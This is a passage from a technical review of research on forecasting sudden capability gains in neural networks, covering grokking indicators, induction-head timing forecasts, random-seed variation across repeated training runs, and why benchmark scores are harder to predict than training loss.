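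This is good evidence that gradual internal change is common in grokking, and that researchers can detect it without first decoding the algorithm. The measures would be less useful as a warning, because a measure that has fallen by only 5% of its eventual drop is easy to overlook, and nobody can calculate that percentage during the run without knowing the final value. Chou and colleagues describe their measures as diagnostic and use them to explain how a network is learning.

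In one of their cases, a monitor set to detect a steady fall in the critical dimension would have missed a late improvement. Networks that start with unusually large weights and train on only 1,000 handwritten digits also improve late on unseen digits, reaching a test score of about 80%, and earlier researchers had counted this as grokking. The critical dimension rose before that improvement because training was making the representations worse. Chou and colleagues conclude that the delay came from a bad training recipe, not from hidden learning.

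Internal measures can themselves change sharply. In *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the variation in a network's representations lay in its five strongest directions, which again requires no knowledge of the algorithm. They trained networks on modular addition, varying the prime and the share of possible sums used as training data. With small primes, the measure rose gradually as the training share increased. With larger primes, it rose more steeply, at a share of about 40%. Differences between seeds near that point also kept growing with the size of the prime, which fits a real transition better than a gradual change whose steepness levels off. These results compare networks at the end of training, so they don't cover timing within a run. But a researcher who enlarged the training set in small steps to watch for the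 change might see little sign of it in one experiment and most of it in the next.

### A check on a task the measures were not built for

Lin and Wang (2026), in *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking*, tested whether the measures from 2022 and 2023 would signal a jump on a different task. Their networks classify pairs of whole numbers between 0 and 47 by whether the two have the same parity (both even or both odd). Because Lin and Wang knew this rule, they could, without decoding anything, build close counterparts of restricted loss and of the feature growth that Barak and colleagues had described. They applied these measures to four runs that showed clear grokking.

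The measures gave almost no advance warning. Restricted loss began to fall only about 50 epochs before the ordinary test loss did. For comparison, in one run on this task the network had fitted all its training data by epoch 375 but reached 95% accuracy on unseen pairs only around epoch 9,600. The weights' distance from their starting values hardly changed after the early part of training. In the last hidden layer, the pattern corresponding to the correct rule stayed near zero until around the time of the jump.

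These four runs show that a lead time observed on one task may not carry over to another, even when researchers know exactly what the network is supposed to learn. But they cover only one task and do not refute the earlier findings, in which the same kinds of measure changed long before the score did.

Lin and Wang found an earlier sign of change. At many points along the flat stretch, they copied the network, raised or lowered the weight decay for 500 epochs, restored it, and trained each copy until it generalised. Early on, these changes had no consistent effect on when the jump came. But from roughly 4,000 epochs before the jump, larger increases reliably brought it forward and larger decreases reliably delayed it. Something inside the network had settled well before the score moved. However, a researcher can learn this only by waiting for the copies to make their own jumps, and mapping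 a single run took 3,310 copies, so the results would come too late to forecast the jump.

### From indicators to forecasts

Most of the work on larger networks is retrospective too. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of AI models, describes cases in which a mechanism formed before the ability it supports. In one, attention patterns that follow grammar appeared before scores on a grammar test improved. In another, the mechanism for recalling facts formed while factual knowledge was at a plateau. But the survey concludes that in nearly all such studies, researchers identified the mechanism after training and then looked for it in saved copies of the network from earlier in the run. It also notes that grokking experiments use far less data than language model training does and repeat it many more times, and that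 nobody has shown that their quantitative results carry over to language models.

A few researchers have proposed signals that can be measured before a sudden gain. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) reviews three of them. Notsawo and colleagues (2023) used oscillations in the loss early in training to predict whether a network would later grok. Their method makes this prediction long before grokking would occur, but it doesn't predict when.

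In a 2025 paper, Aoyama and Wilcox predicted when induction heads would form. Attention heads are the parts of a transformer that fetch information from earlier in the text. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what came next. If a text contains "A B C" and later "A B", it predicts C. This copying helps a model pick up patterns from its prompt, and it tends to appear abruptly. According to Howe, Aoyama and Wilcox based their predictions on the batch size (the number of examples in each training step), the length of text the model processes at once, and statistics about which tokens follow which.

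All of these are known before training starts, so the method could in principle give the longest possible warning. Howe found support for it in five models from Pythia, a public series with saved checkpoints. All five had the same batch size and context length, and all began to copy at about 2.1 billion tokens of training. But the formula predicts the same starting point for every run with the same settings, so it cannot predict which runs will begin to copy earlier or later than others.

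In a 2026 paper, Hennick and Corlouer used an approach with roots in physics to derive indicators from the spectrum of a quantity inside the network, and applied them to four kinds of transition. According to Howe, they reported no lead time, no false-alarm rate, no test of their uncertainty and no comparison with simpler signals. Without these results, nobody can tell whether the indicators are more useful than watching the loss.

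### Forecasting when a network will start to copy

Howe tried to supply the missing figures for induction heads. An induction head depends on another component, a previous-token head, which tells each position in the text which token came before it. Howe asked whether the formation of the previous-token head predicts when copying will appear, and posted the predictions and scoring rules in a public code repository before the experiments that tested them.

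The main experiment used 30 two-layer transformers with identical settings and different seeds. They learned an artificial language in which each token depends on the one just before it, with some passages repeated so that copying improves prediction. Howe counted copying as present once repetition cut a network's loss by at least 2 nats in two consecutive checks. A 2-nat cut corresponds to giving the right token roughly seven times as much probability. The 30 networks reached this point between steps 5,650 and 7,400.

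Runs that formed a previous-token head earlier also began copying earlier, in almost exactly the same order. The rank correlation between the two times was 0.977, where 1 would be a perfect match. The head formed a median of 975 steps before copying appeared, about 15% of the training up to that point, and the lead ranged from 825 to 1,125 steps across runs.

The training loss ranked the runs equally well (0.977), but gave a median lead of only 50 steps, even though Howe picked the best loss threshold with hindsight. In at least one run, the loss crossed the threshold after copying had already appeared. Howe had planned to compare the two signals by rank correlation alone, but reported that this was a mistake, since a signal that only detects the jump as it happens can still rank the runs perfectly. Slight early improvements in copying had a correlation of −0.03 with the date of the jump,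 so a developer watching for them could not have told which network was about to improve.

Howe used 15 of the runs to set a margin of error and then forecast when the other 15 would begin to copy. Each forecast was a 300-step window, issued when the previous-token head formed, and all 15 networks began to copy within their windows. However, much of the warning was available without looking inside the networks. Someone who had seen the first 15 runs could have predicted at step zero that the others would start to copy between about steps 5,650 and 7,400. The internal signal narrowed that range to about a sixth of its width, but only when the run was already 85% of the way to the start of copying.

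The rule then passed two blind tests on new settings, with all its numbers fixed beforehand. In ten runs with a wider network and less repetition in the language, all ten jumps fell within the forecast window. In ten runs on a newly generated language, nine did, which is the share a 90% interval should contain.

A further experiment showed that some of this success was luck. Halving either the learning rate or the batch size more than doubled the delay between the head and the jump, so a rule that always adds 975 steps would have failed. The delay was more stable as a proportion of the total time. Across 80 runs, the warning signal typically came at about 84% of the time to the jump, with a range from 74% to 90%. From this, Howe formed a new rule that copying would take 1.11 to 1.36 times as long to appear as the signal, and the rule held in all five fresh runs used to test it at a new learning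 rate.

The revised rule is less precise, but it still works when the settings change and earlier runs are no longer a guide. If the signal comes at step 5,500, the rule gives a window from about step 6,100 to step 7,500, which is not much narrower than the whole range of the original 30 runs. Howe has no confirmed explanation for the proportion, and it could be different for other abilities or designs.

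### False alarms and changed conditions

To measure false alarms, Howe built 15 networks that would not learn to copy. Ten trained on the same language with the repetition removed, so copying would not help them, and five had only one layer, which is too few for an induction head. The alarm did not go off for any of them. Howe had expected the previous-token head to form in the ten networks trained without repetition and set off false alarms. But in this language a network can predict the next token from the current one alone, so the head is useful only for copying.

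Howe then designed a language in which the head also helped with ordinary prediction, because the next token depended on the previous token as well as the current one. In ten runs where copying could not develop, the head formed anyway, and the alarm went off in all ten. The signal had worked well in the first language, but in this one it was useless for predicting whether copying would develop.

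A combined signal solved the problem by raising the alarm only if the previous-token head had formed and copying performance had begun to improve at the same check. Howe fixed this rule before the runs, and it raised no false alarms in the ten blocked networks. In the ten networks that could learn to copy, it ranked the jumps perfectly and gave a median lead of 1,900 steps. It works because it matches the mechanism better: the network must both form the head and use it for copying. Across all tests in both languages, the combined signal raised no false alarms in 33 blocked networks. With 33 runs, the true rate of false alarms could still be as high as about 9%, and for the harder language alone, with ten runs, about 26%.

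Earlier work in the same paper covered 466 runs of grokking. For networks learning to recognise handwritten digits, a forecaster that combined several internal signals gave a median lead of 10,400 steps, or 60% of the delay before the jump. Howe then tried it on runs with altered training, including some that held the overall size of the weights fixed. It failed because the alterations disturbed the features it had learned to use to avoid false alarms. A forecaster based only on the size of the weights also failed.

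A simpler probe of what the network had learned still gave thousands of steps of warning under the altered training, but was more prone to false alarms on other data. Howe reduced the false alarms and kept a warning of 12,400 steps by combining the probe with a fixed range for the size of the weights. The range came from earlier research on the mechanism and was not fitted to these runs. Thresholds fitted to the data did not transfer between digit recognition and modular arithmetic in either direction.

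Some of the arithmetic networks had formed the structure needed to solve the task, but something else prevented them from generalising. They showed more apparent progress than successful networks did before their jump, so no method could predict the real jumps while keeping false alarms to 5%.

The result that looked most promising came from a probe that did not use the correct answers. Such a probe would be valuable because it might work for abilities that nobody knows how to test. Like Hennick and Corlouer's indicators, it was based on a spectrum, and in an initial validation it gave a lead of 34,200 steps. Howe then ran a confirmation test on new runs, with rules fixed in advance. The probe raised false alarms in networks that never generalised, and it had largely been detecting which runs had altered training rather than which were about to jump. A long lead time can therefore come from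 a difference between groups of runs that has little to do with the ability, though this result does not show that other spectral indicators would fail.

### How far the copying result reaches

Howe's positive result on language models concerns one ability in very small networks. Larger public models offer some support for the order of events. In Pythia and two generations of OLMo, another public series, the previous-token head formed before copying appeared. OLMo-2 had the head but could not copy at 1 billion tokens, and it could copy at the next checkpoint Howe examined, at 21 billion. The gaps between checkpoints are too wide to measure closely how far ahead of copying the head forms, and with one run for each set of settings, nobody can check whether an early head means an early jump. The ability is also not always permanent, since the smallest Pythia model partly lost its induction heads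 later in training.

Researchers could forecast copying because they already knew what an induction head does and which component it needs first. Howe notes that most capabilities that worry developers have no known precursor. To find one, researchers would have to work out the mechanism in a model that already has the capability, or in a smaller model that works the same way, before the model of interest acquires that capability.

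A developer would also need comparison runs. Howe could train dozens of networks on a single graphics card, including some that could never learn to copy, whereas a frontier developer trains a given model once. Howe suggests that developers build a library of runs in which a capability is blocked, either by removing the data it depends on or by changing the network's design, and that they include cases in which the precursor is useful for something else. Without such cases, the alarm in Howe's first language would have appeared to make no errors. Whether a capability appears can also vary with the random seed alone.

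## Repeated training runs and the role of chance

All 30 of Howe's networks learned to copy at roughly the same point in training. Other abilities appear with only some random seeds. This weakens the usual evidence for sudden gains, which is a chart with one trained model at each size. A jump between neighbouring sizes may mean that the larger size makes the ability possible, or only that the larger model happened to get a better seed.

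Suppose models of five sizes have a 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% chance of acquiring an ability, so the chance rises steadily with size. A researcher who trains one model of each size still has a 57% chance of seeing a clean jump, where every model fails up to some size and every larger one succeeds. The jump could come at any size from the second to the fifth. There is also a 41% chance that some model fails after a smaller one succeeds. Using the same random seed at every size doesn't remove this randomness, because networks of different sizes still get unrelated starting weights.

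### Hundreds of runs at each size

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers 200 times at each size on addition and 250 times at each size on counting. The addition networks were trained on numbers of up to 35 digits and then tested on adding 40-digit numbers. The counting networks were tested on sequences twice as long as any in training.

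At many network sizes, the addition results were bimodal, with one cluster of runs that could handle the longer sums and another that mostly failed. As the networks grew, the most common result jumped from failure to success, but the share of runs that got more than 20% of the long sums right rose gradually, as did the average score of those runs. On the counting task, the researchers could pick out two seeds, trained with identical data and settings, that showed different trends as size increased. One seed's scores leapt, while the other's climbed almost in a straight line.

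Zhao and colleagues also found a real threshold, which they call the minimum capacity for the task. A cluster of highly successful addition runs appeared all at once when the networks reached three layers or, in the experiment that varied width, two attention heads per layer. Most runs did not succeed until the networks were well above this size. Someone who trained a single network just above the minimum would probably see it fail and conclude that the ability needs a larger model. If each run had a one in ten chance of success, even ten runs would all fail 35% of the time. A developer worried about a dangerous ability would want to know the minimum capacity, since any model above it might have the ability by luck.

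The odds of success don't always improve with size. When the researchers widened the counting networks without adding layers, average accuracy fell before it recovered. The successful runs kept improving, but fewer runs succeeded. A forecaster who had measured only the narrower networks would have predicted that the odds would keep falling.

### Whether the scoring creates the clusters

The addition score gave credit only for a fully correct answer, which is the kind of score that Schaeffer and colleagues had blamed for apparent jumps. Zhao and colleagues therefore rescored the networks with a continuous error:

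error(f, X) = (1/|X|) · Σₓ maxᵢ L(f, xᵢ)

This error measure takes the loss L of network f on its worst digit xᵢ in each test sum x, then averages these losses over the whole test set X. It has no cutoff, so a small change in the network's probabilities changes the error only slightly. The two clusters remained under this measure.

This shows that the split can appear without an all-or-nothing score, although other continuous scores might not show it. A continuous score can still stretch some differences and compress others. The score used here focuses on the worst digit because a few mistakes would barely change an average over 40 digits.

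### Relearning multiple choice

Training a large language model hundreds of times would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues approximated it with Qwen2.5, a family of openly available models. They replaced the last attention layer and the output layer with random weights, then continued training the whole model on news text mixed with questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on academic subjects. They did this 80 times with different random weights.

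When MMLU questions made up 5% of the mix, most copies of the 0.5-billion-parameter model scored close to zero, below the 25% expected from guessing, because they no longer answered in the required format. At 10%, the copies split into two clusters, one near zero and the other at 25% or above. Above 20%, all 80 copies scored roughly at the guessing level or better. The 1.5-billion-parameter model reached that level at 10%.

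The split also appeared in the log-likelihood of the correct answers, a continuous measure, and a statistical test rejected the hypothesis that the runs formed a single cluster (p < 0.001). But the ordinary training loss formed one smooth cluster across 80 runs, so a developer comparing the runs by that loss would have seen no sign that only some could answer the questions.

These copies kept nearly everything the original model had learned, including most of what it needed for MMLU. They were mainly relearning an answer format, which is easier than acquiring a new ability. They also skipped the stage of training where chance seems to have the most effect. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) found in *The Butterfly Effect* that changing a single weight very early in training reliably made two otherwise identical runs diverge, while the same change later on did not. Pretrained networks were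 orders of magnitude more stable, though this varied greatly between tasks. But wiping a layer disrupts a pretrained model far more than changing one weight does. The Qwen experiment is good evidence that a real language model can split in this way, but the odds of a split in a full pretraining run could be higher or lower than in the experiment.

Zhao and colleagues also trained small language models from scratch on a grammar task. To turn "the dog who doesn't bark does run" into a question, a speaker moves the main verb's "does" to the front. A model might instead learn to move whichever auxiliary verb comes first, which gives "doesn't the dog who bark does run?" The question-forming examples in the training data fitted both rules. With three layers, the 80 runs clustered around 70% on sentences that tell the rules apart. With six layers, most runs scored 100%, but some scored 0% because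 they had consistently learned the wrong rule. The larger models followed one rule more consistently, but a forecaster who knew only their size could not have predicted which rule a given run would learn.

### Ten versions of each Pythia model

Repeated pretraining on ordinary text gives more direct evidence. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained nine new versions of each of five Pythia models, ranging from 14 million to 410 million parameters. With the originals, that made ten seeds per size. Average benchmark scores were generally consistent across seeds, with only two outliers among the fifty runs. But different versions of the same model often disagreed on individual questions. On two science tests, their agreement beyond chance settled at about 0.5, where 1 is perfect agreement.

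In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested the same fifty runs for particular abilities, including finishing a repeated string of numbers, continuing a numbered list, and working out which of two people in a sentence is receiving something. They counted an ability as present once the model's most likely next token was correct.

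Models learned the same ability at very different points in different runs, and in some runs the smaller models never learned it. All ten versions at 160 million and 410 million parameters learned to finish the repeated string. Larger models learned abilities earlier on average, but the timing varied widely between runs at each size.

The probability of the correct token stayed very small until the ability appeared, then rose sharply between one checkpoint and the next. Since this probability is continuous, a strict scoring rule cannot explain the jump. But the checkpoints are 1,000 steps (about 2 billion tokens) apart, so the probability could have risen gradually between them. A flat-looking curve also doesn't rule out large earlier gains on a logarithmic scale, because a probability that rises from one in a million to one in a thousand is still very small.

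To find out what had changed, Baherwani and colleagues compared each model's first successful checkpoint with the one before it. An attention head gives each earlier token a weight, which determines how much information the head takes from that token. They recorded these weights in the successful checkpoint, then ran the same prompt through the earlier one, replacing the weights of one head at a time with the recorded ones and leaving the rest of the network unchanged. They ranked the heads by how much this raised the probability of the correct token. Replacing the weights of the top 16 together recovered most of the missing performance, so the earlier checkpoint could already do most of what the task required but was taking information from the wrong tokens.

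The method explains the jump but cannot predict it, because it requires weights from a model that already has the ability. Even within a single run, the model learned to solve different prompts for the same copying task at different training steps. Baherwani and colleagues also caution that they tested only elementary abilities in models with fewer than a billion parameters.

They suggest that training searches for a useful pattern in each head separately, which would explain why larger models, which have more heads, succeed sooner. If the search were pure luck, with the same small chance of success at every step, the average wait would be predictable but individual waits would vary enormously. With an average of 10,000 steps, one run in ten would finish within about 1,050 steps and another one in ten would need more than 23,000. In the sparse parity networks, by contrast, hidden progress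 built up in every run and none finished very early. The closer the search is to pure luck, the less measuring gradual progress helps predict when an ability will appear in a single run.

### Forecasting the odds

In these experiments, the probability that a run will succeed often changes gradually as models grow. A forecaster who knew that probability exactly could predict how many of a hundred runs would acquire the ability. But if it is 50%, nobody without information specific to a single run can do better than a coin toss at predicting its outcome. Such information becomes available only after training has begun, as with the internal precursor Howe used to predict when individual networks would start copying.

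*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to forecasting the odds. It studies reinforcement learning, in which a model practises a task and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. The researchers trained small models on text puzzles where a familiar tool, such as a key, sometimes stops working and the player has to switch to another. Each model made a group of attempts at each puzzle, and could learn switching from a group only if it had switched and won in at least one attempt. When switching was rare in the original training data, models tended to learn it everywhere or not at all. In 138 of 210 runs, the model learned it for none of the nine rules tested, in 53 for all nine, and in only 19 for some.

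Before reinforcement learning began, the researchers could calculate from the original model how many groups should contain such a win. A run had a 10% chance of learning to switch when about 10 such groups were expected, a 50% chance at 35, and a 90% chance at 80. Which runs succeeded still appeared to be a matter of chance. In one setting where every run had failed, the researchers increased the training budget four- and eightfold, and 15 of 20 runs then succeeded, close to the 15.1 predicted by their fitted curve. Although the expected number of groups can be calculated before training, the researchers fitted the curve to all 400 runs in the main experiment, apparently including these 20, so the match is less impressive than a forecast fixed beforehand would be.

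Most abilities have no such formula, so forecasters would have to estimate the odds from repeated runs, and small samples give only rough estimates. If 10 of 20 runs succeed, the true chance could be anywhere from about 27% to 73%. Forecasters would also have to extrapolate from small models to larger ones, and the counting networks show that the odds can change direction.

Even so, the odds can be useful when many developers are training models. If ten companies each train one model with an independent 10% chance of acquiring a dangerous ability, there is a 65% chance that at least one model will have it. A regulator could act on that figure without knowing which company's model would have the ability.

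### Models that developers train only once

Researchers rarely repeat large pretraining runs. *SPICE* (2026), a paper on distributed training, used a single seed for each setup and noted that other recent pretraining studies had done the same because of the cost. Denain and Wu (2026) estimate in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, including roughly $500 million for the final training runs of released models. Repeating those runs ten times would have cost as much as the whole budget. A hundred runs at a thousandth of the final run's compute would cost a tenth as much as the final run, so developers could afford to measure the odds using small models.

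Chance may affect larger models less. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, found that when larger models were trained with different seeds, their predictions grew more alike again late in training, while those of smaller models never did. But predictions for rare words converged less reliably than those for common words, so the trend may not hold for rare abilities.

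Some sudden gains also happen at predictable times. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found that the timing of induction heads did not depend on model size and hardly changed when they repeated six setups with three seeds each. Chance may matter so little here because repeated phrases are common in ordinary text, so nearly every run includes many examples from which a model can learn to copy.

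The largest models that researchers have trained repeatedly provide evidence mostly about abilities that were improving steadily or had not yet appeared. In *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained ten 7-billion-parameter models that differed only in their starting weights. On most benchmarks, scores typically varied by less than one percentage point. On the standard form of MMLU, all ten models still scored at about chance after 210 billion tokens. The researchers then trained one 13-billion-parameter model for longer, and both its MMLU accuracy and the probability it gave to the correct answer jumped at around 800 billion tokens. Because there was only one such run, the result does not show whether a second would have jumped at the same point.

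Developers can estimate some of the variation without repeating the full training run. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes repeating only the last stage of training for OLMo 2, an open model, with the data in different orders. This can show the effect of chance in the last stage but not in pretraining, because every repeat starts from the same pretrained model. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) trained 20 models with a billion parameters each and found that benchmarks whose scores fluctuated more between the last checkpoints of a single run also varied more between seeds (R² of 0.82). A developer can therefore estimate the ordinary variation in a score from one run. But a model that has failed to learn an ability may score near zero at every late checkpoint, even if most other runs with the same recipe would have learned it.

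## Where predictability is lost between training loss and benchmark scores

Even if every run of a training recipe turned out the same, a developer who had predicted a model's loss would still have to convert that prediction into a test score. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues traced the steps from loss to score on multiple-choice tests in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024). The team included everyone who wrote the 2023 "mirage" paper, which had attributed many apparent jumps to all-or-nothing scoring. The 2024 study found that much of the predictability is lost before answers are marked right or wrong, so giving partial credit does not restore it.

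### From a probability to a mark

Suppose a test asks which gas plants take in during photosynthesis, and offers carbon dioxide, oxygen, nitrogen and hydrogen. A language model gives a probability to every possible continuation of the text, including countless ones that are not on the list. The usual way of marking the question starts from the probabilities of the four listed options and goes through four quantities:

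1. the log-likelihood of the correct answer, log p(correct), which is the loss on that one answer with the sign reversed
2. its probability, p(correct) = exp(log-likelihood)
3. its share among the listed options, p(correct) / Σᵢ p(optionᵢ)
4. accuracy, which is 1 if the correct option has the largest share and 0 otherwise

The Brier score also starts from the shares. With several options it is Σᵢ (yᵢ − shareᵢ)², where yᵢ is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others, and lower is better. Here are invented figures for two models:

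| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "carbon dioxide" (correct) | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| Probability of "oxygen" | 1.2% | 4.5% |
| Probability of "nitrogen" | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| Probability of "hydrogen" | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Log-likelihood of the correct answer | −3.91 | −3.51 |
| Share of the correct answer | 50% | 37.5% |
| Brier score | 0.36 | 0.71 |
| Accuracy | 1 | 0 |

The larger model gives the correct answer a probability of 3%, which is 50% higher than before, so its log-likelihood improves. But it has also learned that texts about plants often mention oxygen, and the probability of "oxygen" rises by more. The larger model therefore gets the question wrong, and its Brier score is worse too. A forecaster who had predicted the 3% exactly would still not know whether the model would answer correctly, because that depends on whether any wrong option has a probability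 above 3%.

### Correlation with compute, question by question

Schaeffer and colleagues tested five families of open models, including Pythia and OLMo, on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. For each question, they calculated the correlation between score and training compute across the models in a family. On ARC Challenge, a school science benchmark, about 90% of questions had a correlation above 0.75 when the score was the log-likelihood of the correct answer. Converting log-likelihoods to probabilities left the rank correlations unchanged, because it keeps the models in the same order. Dividing the correct answer's probability by the total probability of the listed options cut the share of questions above 0.75 to about 40%. Scoring by accuracy lowered it further, and the other benchmarks showed a similar pattern.

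Part of the last drop occurs because accuracy on one question can only be 0 or 1. If the models are evenly spaced in compute and the answer switches once from wrong to right, the rank correlation between accuracy and compute exceeds 0.75 only if the switch comes in the middle half of the range. This cannot explain the drop from 90% to 40%, because the correct option's share is continuous.

Switching from the shares to the Brier score made little or no difference to predictability, even though the Brier score had made LaMDA's jumps disappear in the 2023 paper. The Brier score is continuous, but if the shares change erratically as models grow, so does the score.

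As compute increased, the probabilities of the wrong options usually rose along with that of the correct one. But for any given probability of the correct answer, the probability of the wrong options varied by many orders of magnitude. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest forecasting the probability of each wrong option on each question separately, but leave open whether anyone can do this accurately. They also argue that the fluctuations don't cancel out over a whole benchmark, because moving probability from one wrong option to another may or may not change whether the answer is marked correct. However, their evidence consists of correlations among existing models, and a benchmark's total score could still follow a usable trend even if many of its questions do not.

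### Tests that stay at chance until the loss is low enough

On some tests, even a large fall in the loss brings no improvement at first. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models, with between 300 million and 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and gave them twelve tests. Models with the same pretraining loss did about equally well, whatever their size. Scores improved from the start on eight of the tests, but not on the other four.

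The other four tests were MMLU, a similar exam in Chinese, and a set of maths word problems in English and Chinese. Three models with long training runs did no better than guessing on these tests until their loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to improve. The other 28 models had shorter runs and stayed close to chance throughout. Their scores alone would not have shown that improvement would begin at a loss of about 2.2.

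Du and colleagues rescored the two exams with the probability of the correct answer and with the Brier score, and the turning point remained under both. The Brier score was already improving before the loss reached 2.2, but a model can improve this score without getting better at the questions, by becoming less confident in its guesses. If it puts 70% on one of four options at random and 10% on each of the others, it averages 1.02. If it gives each option 25%, it scores 0.75, and the models did no better than this before the turning point.

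If a developer knows the threshold, a scaling law can turn it into a model size. Du and colleagues use the form L(N) = L∞ + (N₀/N)^α for the loss of a model with N parameters, where L∞ is the lowest loss that any size can reach. An ability with a loss threshold η then appears at

N = N₀ · (η − L∞)^(−1/α)

The researchers could estimate the loss threshold η only because some of their models had already crossed it. Its value of 2.2 also depends on the training text and on how the model splits text into tokens, so another developer couldn't apply it directly to its own models.

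Both of their continuous scores appear to depend on how the correct option compares with the others, which is the step where Schaeffer and colleagues saw predictability fall. The loss on the correct answer alone may have been improving all along. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) describe such a case in *LLMs on the Line*. Mamba, a non-transformer language model, never beat chance on ARC Challenge, yet a smooth formula fit its loss on the correct answers as well as it did on any other test. A developer could have used the formula to predict that loss, but not to predict when Mamba would start to get more questions right.

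### Averages and the tasks inside them

Forecasts do much better on averages over many tests. Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, trained 104 models with up to 6.9 billion parameters on three collections of web text. They first predicted a model's loss L from its size and training data, then converted the loss into an error rate using

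Err(L) = ε − k · exp(−γL)

where ε, k and γ are constants fitted to smaller models. Using a twentieth of the compute, they predicted the average error rate of the 6.9-billion-parameter model over 17 tasks, and did the same for single tasks. The table gives the size of each miss as a percentage of the true error rate:

| Training text | Average of 17 tasks | ARC-Easy (science questions) | LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | HellaSwag (what happens next) |
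|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 0.14% | 29% | 15% | 80% |
| RedPajama | 0.05% | 5% | 14% | 26% |
| RefinedWeb | 2.9% | 26% | 17% | 82% |

All three individual tasks are among the 17 in the average. An average can be far easier to predict than its parts because irregularities in one task offset those in another. But predicting the average is little help in forecasting a dangerous ability. If one of the 17 tasks went from 0% to 85% while the others did not change, the average would rise by only five points, and a forecaster could predict that rise without knowing which task it would come from.

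Gadre and colleagues chose 17 of 46 available tasks, keeping those on which at least one small model scored ten points or more above chance. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) plotted scores on all 46 against the loss. Only 18, or 39%, improved smoothly and predictably, close to a straight line after a standard transformation. Of the other 28, some got worse as the loss fell, some changed direction, some improved too erratically to extrapolate, and some showed no trend. Others stayed flat and then rose steeply, a pattern that Lourie, Hu and Cho call breakthrough scaling and that fits the definition of a sudden capability gain.

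The 39% figure comes from one set of tasks and fairly small models, and would probably be different for larger models. Some tasks without a trend may have been too hard for any of the models. But a developer who sees flat scores cannot tell whether they will stay flat or are about to rise sharply.

The trends also depended on seemingly minor choices. To compare models trained on different text, researchers measure their loss on a common validation text. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, models trained on RedPajama seemed to improve sooner than models trained on C4 when the validation text came from C4, but later when it was computer code. On CommonsenseQA, scores changed direction as the loss fell in one research group's models but improved steadily in another's. The second group's test offered a different number of answer choices, and other details also differed. BoolQ,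 a set of yes-or-no questions, appeared to have no trend in the second group's models only because their losses covered too narrow a range.

A team at Apple reached a more optimistic conclusion. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, skipped the loss altogether and fitted accuracy Q directly to training compute C:

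−log Q = A / C^α

For multiple-choice tests, they first rescaled Q so that guessing scores zero. They fitted A and α separately for each of twelve popular benchmarks and predicted the scores of models with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The average error was 2 percentage points, and the largest was 5.6, on maths word problems. They argue that predicting scores through an intermediate measure compounds the errors of two fits. Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, had used such a two-step method because ordinary power laws for the loss did not describe individual tasks accurately.

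The Apple result is good evidence that scores on single benchmarks can be predictable once models have begun to improve on them. Krajewski and colleagues fitted the formula only to runs that scored at least five points above chance, because lower scores were too noisy. That cutoff is sensible for predicting an established skill, but it would leave no data to fit for an ability that every existing model lacks.

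### Holding the training data fixed

Several of these disagreements become easier to understand when one separates models that share their training data from models that don't. Mayilvahanan and colleagues compared more than 6,000 checkpoints and found that a model's loss on the correct answers to a test follows from its loss on general text:

L_test ≈ K · (L_text − E_text)^κ + E_test

The two E terms are the lowest losses reachable on each kind of text, and K and κ are fitted constants. Changing the training data shifted this curve substantially, but the model's size, context length and even basic design made little difference.

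*Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) reports a similar pattern for test scores. In models with 14 to 600 million parameters, scores on each task lay on a single curve when plotted against validation loss, whether training had repeated the same text or added paraphrases of it. Lourie, Cho and colleagues named this relation the perplexity-capability correspondence in *Small-Scale Experiments* (October 2026), meaning that models trained on the same data that reach the same loss have the same capabilities. They add that those capabilities may still be hard to predict.

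The correspondence between loss and abilities is very useful for choosing between two designs. The design that reaches a given loss with less compute also reaches the corresponding abilities with less compute, so a developer can compare the two without knowing what those abilities are. To forecast a particular ability, however, the developer must know which loss it corresponds to, and can read this off the curve only if some model has already reached that loss.

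A developer also has to predict the loss itself. Lourie, Cho and colleagues made independent estimates of the same scaling law, each from 128 training runs of models with 4 to 34 million parameters. The estimates agreed well near the scale of those runs but diverged at larger scales, because small sampling errors produced very different values for the lowest reachable loss. The correspondence between loss and benchmark scores also breaks when the training data change, as they often do between one generation of models and the next.

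Loss is a much less reliable predictor of benchmark scores when models have different training histories. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) ranked 18 open reasoning models from six families by their loss on general web text. The ranking had an average correlation of only 0.36 with the models' results on six hard tests of maths, science, general knowledge and programming.

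### Replacing the loss with richer signals

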